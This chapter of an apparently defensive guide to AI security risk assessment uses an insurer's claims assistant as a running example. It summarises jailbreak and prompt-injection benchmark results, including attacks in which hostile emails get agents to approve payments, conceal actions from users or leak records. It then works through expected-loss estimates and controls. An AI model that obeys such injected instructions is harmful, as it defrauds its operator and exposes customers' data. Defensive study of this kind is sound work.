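The stated conditions include the definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

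Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier for the insurer, because it can count an attack as successful only if the payment system receives an approval, and it doesn't need a language model to check that.

It also matters a great deal who wrote the attacks. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI uses *agent hijacking* to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. It tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time, on routine office tasks in AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich. The agents came across hostile instructions in the data they worked with. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

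CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments they had not been designed for.

Both tests used the same model. An insurer that had stopped testing at the 11% result would have measured old attacks accurately but known very little about what a determined fraudster could do.

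The average also combined tasks that differ widely in harm. One set of five hostile tasks, which had an average success rate of 57%, ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that some tasks succeeded far more often than others and recommends looking at each one separately. The insurer should do the same, because an email that makes the assistant approve a payment has a far greater impact than one that makes it write an odd sentence.

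### The 2026 competition

A much larger successor, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

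CAISI's 81% is the success rate of finished attacks, whereas the competition's lower rates also count every failed experiment on the way to a working attack. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally fooled, at least half worked again. A fraudster's chance of success per attempt might therefore be about 1 in 200 when starting from nothing, but closer to 1 in 2 with a purchased attack that already works.

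Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. The bound seems right for an average attempt by someone who has to discover an attack, but not for a criminal who reuses one. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security, since participants spread their effort unevenly across models and methods.

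The precision of these figures can mislead. For agents that use tools, the rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it doesn't account for the possibility that next year's attackers will have better methods.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. The organisers have acted on this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has run six times, most recently in August 2026.

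One successful test is enough to show that an attack is possible. The insurer can also use the success rate to compare two models or two versions of a system prompt fairly, if the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of success stay the same. The rate can also serve as an estimate of the chance of success per attempt if the test attacks resemble the ones the insurer will face, which is the hardest condition to meet.

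### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The formula calculates the chance that every attempt fails and subtracts it from 1. Suppose the insurer's tests suggest that a hostile email succeeds 2% of the time, and it expects 50 such emails a year. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 64%.

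Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. A fraudster might have 50 designs for a hostile email, of which one always works and 49 never do. Sending one randomly chosen design 50 times has a 2% chance of success, while sending each design once is certain to succeed, even though the average success rate per email is 2% in both cases.

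In CAISI's tests, trying each of the five hostile tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. For independent attempts that each have a 57% chance of success, the formula predicts practically 100%. The likely reason for the difference is that some tasks almost never worked, so repeating them didn't help much. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, uses a model that allows for this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success and treating attempts as independent only for the same request.

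Attackers who learn from failure have the opposite effect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attacks and then with an attacker who had up to 64 attempts and could revise the attack after each failure. The table compares the results for four of the agents with the formula's predictions based on the success rate of the fixed attacks.

| Model behind the agent | Success of fixed attacks | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Success with revised attacks |
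|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula greatly overestimates attackers' success against Sonnet 5 and greatly underestimates it against GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5. It also ranks the models in the wrong order. Fixed attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but revised attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5.

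The success rate also depends on the kind of harm. Against Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded in 40.57% of tasks where they only had to change the agent's answer, but in 7.90% of tasks where they had to make it change something in an application. Approving a payment is in the second, harder group. A 2% success rate for a single email is therefore not absurd for the claims assistant, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

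*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting how success grows with each attempt. Otherwise, a tester can stop at whichever point looks best. The insurer's report should also state whether the attempts were copies of one email, separate designs, or revisions made after failures.

### A clean test

Suppose the insurer improves its system prompt, sends 200 hostile emails and finds that none succeeds. It would be wrong to record the success rate as zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

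*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this limit.) At 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 emails is still 53%.

The insurer would need about 2,900 tests without a success to show with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 5%. It can automate that many, but they have to be different enough to count as separate tests. If the 200 emails were small variations on five designs, they provide much weaker evidence than 200 separate tests would. Even thousands of failed attacks are evidence only about the kinds of attack the insurer tried.

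### Both threats in money

Money works equally well as a scale for a hostile email, a stolen credential and a model's accidental error. The insurer first has to estimate what each incident would cost. People tend to forget some of the costs, and Huwyler's taxonomy of November 2025 can help the insurer identify them. It sorts 53 kinds of AI threat into nine domains, such as misuse, poisoning, privacy and drift, and connects each domain to five types of loss. The taxonomy covers only AI systems, but the insurer could use the same five types for conventional threats. The figures below are invented.

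| Type of loss | Successful email injection | Stolen payment credential |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: false payments and correcting the records | 8,000 euros | 600,000 euros |
| Confidentiality: finding out whose data leaked | 9,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| Availability: handlers do the work while the assistant or payment system is off | 6,000 euros | 80,000 euros |
| Legal: advice and dealing with regulators | 4,000 euros | 60,000 euros |
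| Reputation: customers who leave | 3,000 euros | 40,000 euros |
| Total | 30,000 euros | 800,000 euros |

The false payment accounts for at most 500 of the 30,000 euros. Most of the cost comes from switching off the assistant, checking which other claims it wrongly approved and finding out whether it revealed anybody's records. When a thief has the credential, false payments make up most of the loss, because the thief can send hundreds of approvals before anyone notices.

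Huwyler tested the taxonomy by sorting 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. Every incident fitted a domain, which shows that the categories are broad enough, but Huwyler did not test whether they help anyone estimate losses. Misuse made up 61% of the incidents and unreliable outputs 27%. These percentages cannot be used as the insurer's likelihoods, because misuse includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection, and the database does not record how many AI systems had no incident.

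The *expected loss* is the average yearly cost over many imagined years. For the emails, the insurer multiplies 50 attempts a year by a 2% success rate to get one expected success a year. Each success costs 30,000 euros, so the expected loss is also 30,000 euros a year. Unlike the 64% figure, this calculation doesn't require the attempts to be independent, because the average number of successes is the same whether they come one at a time or in clusters. For the credential, a 3% yearly chance of losing 800,000 euros gives an expected loss of 24,000 euros a year.

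So the email threat comes first, but not by much. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Email injection | Stolen credential | Larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 euros | 24,000 euros | Injection |
| Emails succeed 1% of the time | 15,000 euros | 24,000 euros | Credential |
| 150 hostile emails arrive, not 50 | 90,000 euros | 24,000 euros | Injection |
| Each injection costs 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 24,000 euros | Credential |
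| The chance of theft is 5% | 30,000 euros | 40,000 euros | Credential |
| The theft costs 400,000 euros | 30,000 euros | 12,000 euros | Injection |

The credential ranks first if the emails' success rate is below 1.6%, and the clean test of 200 emails gave an upper limit of about 1.5%. The credential also ranks first if the chance of theft is above 3.75% instead of 3%, and nobody at the insurer knows that chance to the nearest percentage point.

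Expected loss also doesn't show how losses are spread across years. The credential threat costs the insurer 800,000 euros in three years out of 100 and nothing in the rest. The email threat is more like a regular expense. If attempts were independent, three or more injections would succeed in only about 8% of years. A large insurer may not care about the difference, but a small one that could not survive a loss of 800,000 euros should deal with the credential threat first, even though that threat has the lower expected loss.

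### A quantitative model in six steps

Changing one input at a time gives no idea of what happens when all of them are uncertain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, set out a fuller method with six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
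2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on a benchmark, that could show how much an AI model helps attackers.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
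6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The experts give ranges as well as their best guesses. They use a variant of the Delphi method, in which people estimate separately, see each other's reasoning and then revise. Finally, a *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

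Murray and colleagues applied the method to criminals who use language models in cyberattacks, and published the detailed results in a companion paper. This shows that people can carry out the six steps, but not that the forecasts are right. The researchers note that there is too little data on real harm from AI to check such models properly. Because few people are experts in both AI and a particular field of risk, the researchers also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

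The insurer's question is different, namely what attackers could do to its own AI, but most of the method still applies. The insurer could break the email threat into ten fraudsters who send five emails each, a 2% success rate and a cost of 30,000 euros. In steps four and five, its attack success rate would replace the benchmark score as evidence of how likely the model is to obey.

Suppose the insurer's experts settle on these ranges and are 90% sure of each:

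| Input | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 50 | 10 to 250 |
| Success rate of an email | 2% | 0.5% to 8% |
| Cost of a successful injection | 30,000 euros | 10,000 to 90,000 euros |
| Yearly chance that a thief uses the credential | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| Cost of the theft | 800,000 euros | 200,000 to 3.2 million euros |

If the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the expected yearly loss has a 90% range of about 2,700 to 330,000 euros for the emails and about 4,100 to 141,000 euros for the credential. The email threat has the larger expected loss in only about 55% of draws.

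### Numbers or coarse ratings

Murray and colleagues argue that assessors can learn from a numerical estimate because it can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction of a "significant" increase in fraud, but if an assessor predicts ten successful injections and the insurer finds one, somebody has to explain the difference. Numbers also allow fixed limits, such as the US aviation requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Huwyler argues that a board can't use a red square in a grid to decide how much money to set aside.

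Aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, and parts don't adapt to a safety assessment the way fraudsters can. The insurer, by contrast, has perhaps one or two incidents of its own to learn from, and most other companies keep theirs private. With so little data, the result depends largely on the experts' assumptions, and a figure such as 30,000 euros can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. OWASP seems to see some value in a less numerical approach too, since its scoring project is also working on a method in which organisations set priorities by following a decision tree.

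But coarse ratings still depend on guesses. To put the credential in the lowest likelihood band, the insurer has to believe the chance of theft is below 5%, and the grid makes it easy to forget that anyone made that judgement. When somebody invents a better attack, a rating of "medium" also goes out of date as quickly as a number does.

The best compromise is probably to estimate in numbers, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty, and to report in bands. The insurer would record both threats as costing tens of thousands of euros a year and treat them as tied. It would label each rating with the date, the inputs and the change that would alter the order. Coarse ratings are enough, without a simulation, to rank threats that are far apart, such as a stolen credential and a misspelt reply to a customer.

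When two threats have similar ratings, the ranges also show what to find out next. The widest range in the insurer's table is for the number of hostile emails, and it is one of the easiest to narrow. Staff could count the emails in last year's inbox that contain hidden instructions.

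## Choosing controls and stating the residual risk

The insurer rated its two threats as roughly equal, at about 30,000 euros a year for hostile emails and 24,000 euros for the stolen payment credential. For each threat, it can add a control, pay someone else to cover the loss (through insurance, for example), accept the risk, or stop doing whatever creates the risk.

Most of the guidance on controls refers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for *least privilege*, the rule that users and programs should have only the permissions they need. NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general, so someone has to work out which controls matter for a language model and how they apply to it.

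### SAFE-AI's procedure

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, by Kressel and colleagues, does this for US federal agencies, which generally follow the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework: prepare, categorise the system by how much harm its failure could do, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. SAFE-AI adds AI considerations to the prepare, select and assess steps and leaves the other four largely unchanged.

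SAFE-AI extends four of the 18 tasks in NIST's Prepare step. The organisation brings in AI specialists, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, uses SAFE-AI in its organisation-wide risk assessment, and checks that the controls its systems share also work for AI. A company-wide malware scanner, for instance, may not detect an ordinary sentence that gives a language model an instruction.

In the Select step, the assessor looks up threats in a table that draws on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The table has a row for each threat and a column for each system element, and each cell lists the relevant SP 800-53 controls. The row also describes the concern and the residual risk. The organisation adapts the controls to its own system and writes them into its security plan. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that such a plan should include.

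In the Assess step, the assessor interviews the people responsible for the system. SAFE-AI provides questions for each control, along with sample answers with blanks to fill in. The rules for reporting the results and planning repairs stay the same, so an agency can use SAFE-AI without replacing its process.

### Following prompt injection through the tables

Kressel and colleagues list six controls for indirect prompt injection, all for the AI platform. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the claims assistant.

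| Control | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Let the assistant approve only the payments its job requires |
| AU-06, review of audit records | Check which emails the assistant retrieved before each approval |
| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Let only named staff edit the system prompt |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | Scan incoming emails for hidden instructions |
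| SI-04, system monitoring | Raise an alarm when approvals suddenly increase |
| SI-10, input validation | Remove invisible text before the model reads an email |

One interview question for AC-06 is what prevents a language model from having too much autonomy and what limits its access to information. The insurer might answer that the assistant can read the claims database and approve payments of up to 500 euros. That fills in the blanks in the model answer, but the assessor should also ask what stops the assistant from approving a claim with a high fraud score, because the only safeguard at the moment is the instructions given to the model.

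The SI-10 question is less useful because it covers only which input checks the platform has against indirect prompt injection. A filter that stops 95% of attacks and one that stops 5% would produce the same answer. The assessor should ask for the attack success rate with and without the filter.

Kressel and colleagues give two reasons why some risk remains after these controls. Attackers can inject prompts through any data source that the organisation doesn't control. And nobody can examine a model's logic the way they would examine ordinary software, so text that looks harmless may exploit an unknown flaw. Kressel and colleagues explain the residual risk well but don't estimate its size, so the insurer has to make its own estimate before it can compare the email threat with the credential.

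The row for excessive agency has two further recommendations: human approval for all actions, and a permission check in the systems the AI uses. Neither appears in the row for indirect prompt injection, although both would limit what an injected instruction could achieve. An assessor should therefore look up the weakness an attack exploits as well as the attack itself.

SAFE-AI addresses the stolen credential less completely. Its list of 100 controls omits IA-05, the control for managing passwords and keys. This may not be a mistake, since Kressel and colleagues expect the security plan to address conventional risks as well. But an insurer that used only their list would miss an obvious control for a stolen credential.

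### Control overlays

A *control overlay* adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system or situation. It selects controls, adjusts their wording or settings, and explains how to apply them, so that each organisation doesn't have to repeat the same work.

NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, to comply with the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal documents. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, proposes five use cases:

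1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI
3. Using a single AI agent
4. Using several AI agents together
5. Security controls for AI developers

The insurer would need the single-agent overlay for its assistant and the predictive one for its fraud classifier. It might also need the developers' overlay, because its own staff trained the classifier.

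NIST (2026) released an outline of the predictive overlay in January for discussion at a workshop. It has two example systems. One predicts equipment failures and orders maintenance. The other screens job applicants' CVs, and its model is updated after interviews and hires. The CV system resembles the fraud classifier because strangers supply the input and later outcomes feed back into training.

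NIST's method is to match the attacks in its own catalogue (by Vassilev and colleagues) to SP 800-53 controls, identify which controls the organisation should already have, and tailor them to the use case. NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. An insurer that hasn't would need to implement them first.

The outline's summary table lists 11 sample controls. NIST plans to add explanation to all of them and specify a setting for one, vulnerability scanning, but not to change the basic requirement of any. For least privilege, the explanation applies minimum access rights to models and data pipelines as well as people. If the full overlay follows this pattern, it will support ETSI's view that AI security is part of cybersecurity. However, a classifier that returns a score is an easier case than an agent that may follow instructions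 in the text it reads.

NIST planned to issue drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the project page still listed only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST plans to issue the volume on agents last, so the insurer will have to choose the assistant's controls without it.

### RAND's questionnaire

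An organisation with no framework of its own may prefer to start with a questionnaire. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, provides one and uses the answers to give advice on which controls to implement. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* includes comparable questions about whether an organisation has a complete inventory of its models and datasets, and whether someone could tamper with them undetected.

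The guide that accompanies RAND's tool also ranks controls. The researchers match each control to threats listed by OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). They then calculate a weighted sum of these threats and rank the controls, starting with those that could reduce risk most, as RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* explains.

A weighted sum tends to favour controls that address many threats. Suppose excessive agency had a weight of 5 and four other threats each had a weight of 2. A control that addressed only excessive agency would score 5, and one that addressed the other four would score 8. That ranking would be wrong for a company whose main danger is an agent with too much power.

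Real controls raise the same difficulty. RAND lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a control for five threats, including excessive agency and model theft. This would do little about the insurer's hostile emails, because anyone can email the insurer. RAND presents the ranking as a starting point and warns that an organisation's own risks may differ. Using it as a starting point seems right.

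### The Defense Department's rules on exceptions

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a guide to adapting its security controls for AI, with tables that match threats, largely drawn from ATLAS, to controls at each stage of a system's life. In the second version, DoD (2025) lets system owners depart from the standard set of controls if they document each departure for the official who authorises the system. Owners can't use this freedom, which DoD calls tailoring, to accept "unmanageable risks" or skip steps. If a departure leaves a risk untreated, the organisation must track that risk and close it.

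DoD also has rules for serious flaws found in scans. Administrators fix the infrastructure or application around the model, and the AI team then retests the model in case the fix has made it perform worse. If administrators can't fix the flaw before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse to authorise the system or write a justification for deploying it that states the residual risk. This prevents an organisation from accepting a risk merely because nobody objected.

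### Duties along the supply chain

A supplier owns the insurer's language model, so the insurer can't repair the model and relies on information from the supplier. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-4 requires the insurer to assess the hosted model's AI-specific risks and to carry out due diligence.

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to warn system operators about unresolved threats, and operators to warn users. Each warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do about it. For example, the supplier might warn the insurer that its latest model still sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. The insurer would then tell its handlers not to rely on the assistant's summary of an email.

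Under provision 5.2.3-3, developers and system operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. This makes sense because the supplier didn't test its model with the insurer's system prompt, search index and payment tool. The insurer could send its 200 hostile test emails to any new model before adopting it.

Provision 5.1.3-3 recommends that system operators get assurance that any outside party responsible for a risk can deal with it. DoD is stricter and requires its organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. A military department can probably insist on this more easily than an insurer that buys the same model as thousands of other companies.

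Since the supplier may not have adopted ETSI's standard, the insurer should put the duty to report unresolved threats in their contract. It also needs to check that the supplier does what it promised, and OWASP's AI Exchange guide has separate steps for arranging responsibility and verifying it. Even if the supplier reports a weakness, the insurer still bears the loss when a fraudster uses it to get a false claim paid.

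### One control for each path

To counter the hostile emails, the insurer is considering filtering emails before they enter the search index or limiting what the assistant can do with the payment tool. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for systems in operation recommend both kinds of measure.

Suppose a filter blocks 80% of the emails that would otherwise have fooled the model. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 1 to 0.2 a year, and the expected annual loss falls from 30,000 to 6,000 euros.

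To limit the payment tool, the insurer could use the cheaper check from the threat model, in which the application server refuses any claim with a high fraud score. This wouldn't slow down ordinary work, because the assistant was never supposed to approve high-scoring claims. The insurer would be moving that rule from the model's instructions into software, where an email can't override it.

The model would still obey about one hostile email a year. Suppose that nine in ten of these emails support a claim with a high fraud score. The server refuses the approval, so the insurer doesn't pay the claim, can keep the assistant running and knows which claim to investigate. Assume that the only remaining cost is the 9,000 euros for finding out whose data leaked. The tenth email supports a claim with a low score, gets through and costs the full 30,000 euros. The average cost is then

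0.9 × 9,000 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 11,100 euros

| Treatment | Emails the model obeys each year | Average cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30,000 euros | 30,000 euros |
| Filter that blocks 80% | 0.2 | 30,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
| Filter that blocks 30% | 0.7 | 30,000 euros | 21,000 euros |
| Payment limit | 1 | 11,100 euros | 11,100 euros |
| Payment limit and 80% filter | 0.2 | 11,100 euros | 2,220 euros |
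| Payment limit and 30% filter | 0.7 | 11,100 euros | 7,770 euros |

The filter is better if it blocks more than 63% of the emails that would have worked. It may well do so in a test, as the fixes in the STRIDE-AI experiment did. But attackers can revise their emails until they get past a filter, and CAISI's tests showed that new attacks can work much better than old ones. A better-written email can't make the server ignore a high fraud score, so the payment limit is the safer choice if the insurer can have only one control.

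Filters also block legitimate emails. If the insurer receives 40,000 customer emails a year and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, handlers have to recover 400 emails, while the filter prevents less than one successful attack.

RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, however, recommends giving priority to controls on data, including training data and the text a model receives. This is good advice for the fraud classifier, because the payment limit works only if the fraud scores are sound. Someone who poisoned the training data could get a false claim past the server without fooling the language model. Input controls would also reduce data leaks, which the payment limit doesn't prevent.

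For the stolen credential, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes keeping keys in dedicated encrypted storage among its design-phase controls. This lowers the chance that a programmer leaves a key in a code repository. Another control, identified through the threat model, is to have the payment system accept the credential only from the application server, which still offers protection after a theft. If one in ten thieves who find the credential could also break into that server, the yearly chance of a loss falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the expected loss from 24,000 to 2,400 euros.

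The two controls also support each other. Once the credential works only from the application server, someone who steals it can't bypass the fraud-score check by contacting the payment system directly. But an intruder who takes over the server can now defeat both controls, so the insurer has a stronger reason to keep the server patched.

With the payment limit and the restricted credential in place, the combined expected loss is 13,500 euros a year. Having a handler confirm every payment would reduce it further. But if the assistant approves 20,000 small claims a year and each check takes three minutes, the checks would take 1,000 hours. At 40 euros an hour, they would cost 40,000 euros a year, nearly three times the loss they could prevent.

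### Accepting a threat that nobody can fix

Companies often accept a residual risk when it falls below a limit they set in advance. Suppose the insurer tolerates an expected loss of 15,000 euros a year from any one threat. After treatment, the expected loss is 2,400 euros for the credential and 11,100 euros for the emails, so both are within the limit. But the insurer's range for hostile emails went up to 250 a year, and at that number the expected loss from them is 55,500 euros, which exceeds the limit.

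Risk acceptance is also often meant to be temporary. A company might run an unpatched server for two weeks while it waits for the fix. ekr (2026) acknowledges in *ai security policy*, a working draft from July, that no such fix is known for prompt injection. DoD's rule that organisations must track and close untreated risks is therefore hard to apply. Someone might close the entry for prompt injection because a filter is in place, even though the threat remains. The insurer should give the entry a review date instead of a completion date.

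The company could accept the threat without restricting the assistant further, as companies accept that some employees will believe phishing emails. But employees differ, and one who suspects an email can warn the others. Every conversation with the assistant uses the same model, so an email that works once may work many times before anyone notices, a danger that an average yearly loss doesn't show.

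Restricting the system makes the decision depend less on guesses about attackers. The insurer can assume that every hostile email succeeds and estimate how much damage those emails could do. This assumption is too pessimistic for comparing threats but useful for setting permissions. If the insurer caps the assistant's approvals at 10,000 euros a day, for example, an attack that goes unnoticed for three days can cost at most 30,000 euros in false payments.

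The harm from leaked records is harder to limit, because a disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has read a customer's medical details. The insurer should at least restrict the assistant to retrieving the current claimant's records and emails.

Not deploying is the right choice when the worst outcome would be intolerable and the restriction that prevents it would also make the system useless. Suppose the insurer wanted the assistant to change customers' bank details whenever an email requested it. A fraudster could redirect large payments that handlers had properly approved, and having a handler check every change would defeat the purpose of automating them. The insurer should leave that function out, even if it lets the same model approve small claims. Accepting or rejecting each permission separately therefore makes more sense than making one decision about prompt injection as a whole.

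The insurer's tolerance also covers only its own financial losses. The 30,000 euros includes the cost of finding out whose data leaked, but not the harm to those customers, who had no say in the decision. The insurer should record that harm separately so that a low expected loss doesn't hide it.

Its entries for the two threats might look like this:

| | Hostile email | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
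| Control | The server checks the fraud score before each approval | The payment system accepts the credential only from the server |
| Expected yearly loss before the control | 30,000 euros | 24,000 euros |
| Expected yearly loss after the control | 11,100 euros, or 55,500 if 250 emails arrive | 2,400 euros |
| What remains | False claims with low scores, leaked records | A thief or employee who controls the server |
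| Harm to others | Customers lose their privacy | Little direct harm |
| Decision | Accept for small payments with a daily cap; restrict access to records | Accept |
| Who accepts it | Head of claims | Head of finance |

The head of claims accepts the residual risk from the emails because the claims department owns the assistant's permissions and can reduce them. The security team can estimate the risk and recommend controls, but it shouldn't accept the risk of a loss that another department would bear.

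## What counts as a material update and how to reassess after one

The heads of claims and finance accepted the remaining risks of the claims assistant as it stood on a particular date, with a particular version of the language model and set of permissions. A *material update* is a change to the system, its use or its surroundings that could alter the result of the last assessment. NCSC-IE treats AI security as a continuous process because new data, model updates and users' behaviour can create vulnerabilities after deployment.

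The word "could" is difficult to apply because almost any change could matter, and the insurer can't repeat the whole assessment for a change as small as a spelling correction in the system prompt.

### Four published tests

ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1.1, a "shall" requirement, has the lowest threshold. Whenever "a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated", at any point in the AI system's life, threat modelling and risk management have to cover the security risks this creates. ETSI doesn't define a setting or a configuration option, and neither term obviously covers a new group of users or a model the supplier has replaced.

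Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends but does not require that developers treat major updates to an AI system "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test the system's security again. ETSI doesn't explain what makes an update major. The recommendation applies to the insurer, as the assistant's developer, as well as to the supplier.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile uses an outcome from the general cybersecurity framework, ID.RA-07: "Changes and exceptions are managed, assessed for risk impact, recorded, and tracked". Megas and colleagues add that organisations should record any change to hardware, software, configuration values or training data. They warn that even small changes may bring risks "which are unknowable ahead of time", and that the only way to learn the effect of changing a model may be to change it and test the result. They set no threshold for deciding which recorded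 changes to test, and if they are right about small changes, a threshold based on size wouldn't work.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on the market or into service. The change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or result in "a modification to the intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed". The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, and an outside company that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

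*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses the questions this leaves open. Nobody has settled how strongly a change must affect compliance to count as material, or when widening a system's purpose amounts to modifying that purpose. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. The result also depends on what the provider planned for. A provider that describes future retraining in its first assessment may be able to retrain without a new one, while a competitor that left it out needs a new assessment for the same change.

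The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, so this definition may never bind the insurer. A more useful test for security comes from draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which CERRE also describes. The test is whether a software update introduces new ways to attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a risk already on the list. An assessor can often answer these questions about a new tool by looking at the data flow diagram, but has to run tests to answer them about a new model.

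### Hard cases

The table applies three of the tests to six changes to the claims assistant. It leaves out ETSI's provision on major updates because whether a change qualifies would depend entirely on what "major" means.

| Change | ETSI's rule on settings | Changes that NIST's draft lists | EU definition, if the assistant were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Yes | Yes, as configuration | Only if compliance or purpose changes |
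| New documents in the search index | Probably not | No | Unlikely for more of the same kind |
| New tool | Yes | Yes, as software | Likely |
| Wider user group | Only if a setting changes too | No | Unclear |
| Supplier's unannounced model change | Unclear | Yes, but the insurer doesn't know to record it | Depends on what the provider foresaw |
| Many small changes | Each one separately | Each one separately | Unclear |

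Even a small edit to the system prompt can matter. Suppose the claims department finds the assistant's replies too stiff and deletes a sentence telling it to treat emails as information rather than instructions. Nobody can tell from reading the new prompt how many more hostile emails will succeed, so every edit should go through the automated tests, however harmless it looks.

A new source of documents is a material update. If the insurer starts indexing reports from repair firms, a new group of outsiders can write text that the model reads, so the threat model needs to include them. Individual documents can't each trigger a reassessment, because every customer email is a new document.

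A new tool is almost always a material update, even if it can't move money. For example, a tool that opens links in customers' emails could let an injected instruction send private records to an attacker's website. A review of the tool alone would miss this risk, because it comes from combining the tool with permissions the assistant already has.

A wider user group may involve no technical change. In CERRE's example, a retailer's recruitment system passed its assessment for entry-level jobs, and the retailer then uses it for every job it advertises. If the insurer opened its assistant to customers in another country, the assistant might receive more hostile emails, and its filters might work less well in the new language. Using the assistant to price health insurance would be a bigger change, because the AI Act lists that purpose as high-risk.

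Unannounced model changes are the hardest to deal with, because the insurer can't assess a change it doesn't know about. ETSI requires system operators to tell their users before updating a model, but only recommends that developers help operators with model changes, for instance with preview access and versioned interfaces. The insurer should put preview access and versioned interfaces in its contract, along with a notice period. A replacement model may also have functions the insurer doesn't need. If it can read images, a photograph of a broken window could contain written instructions to the model. ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of such functions.

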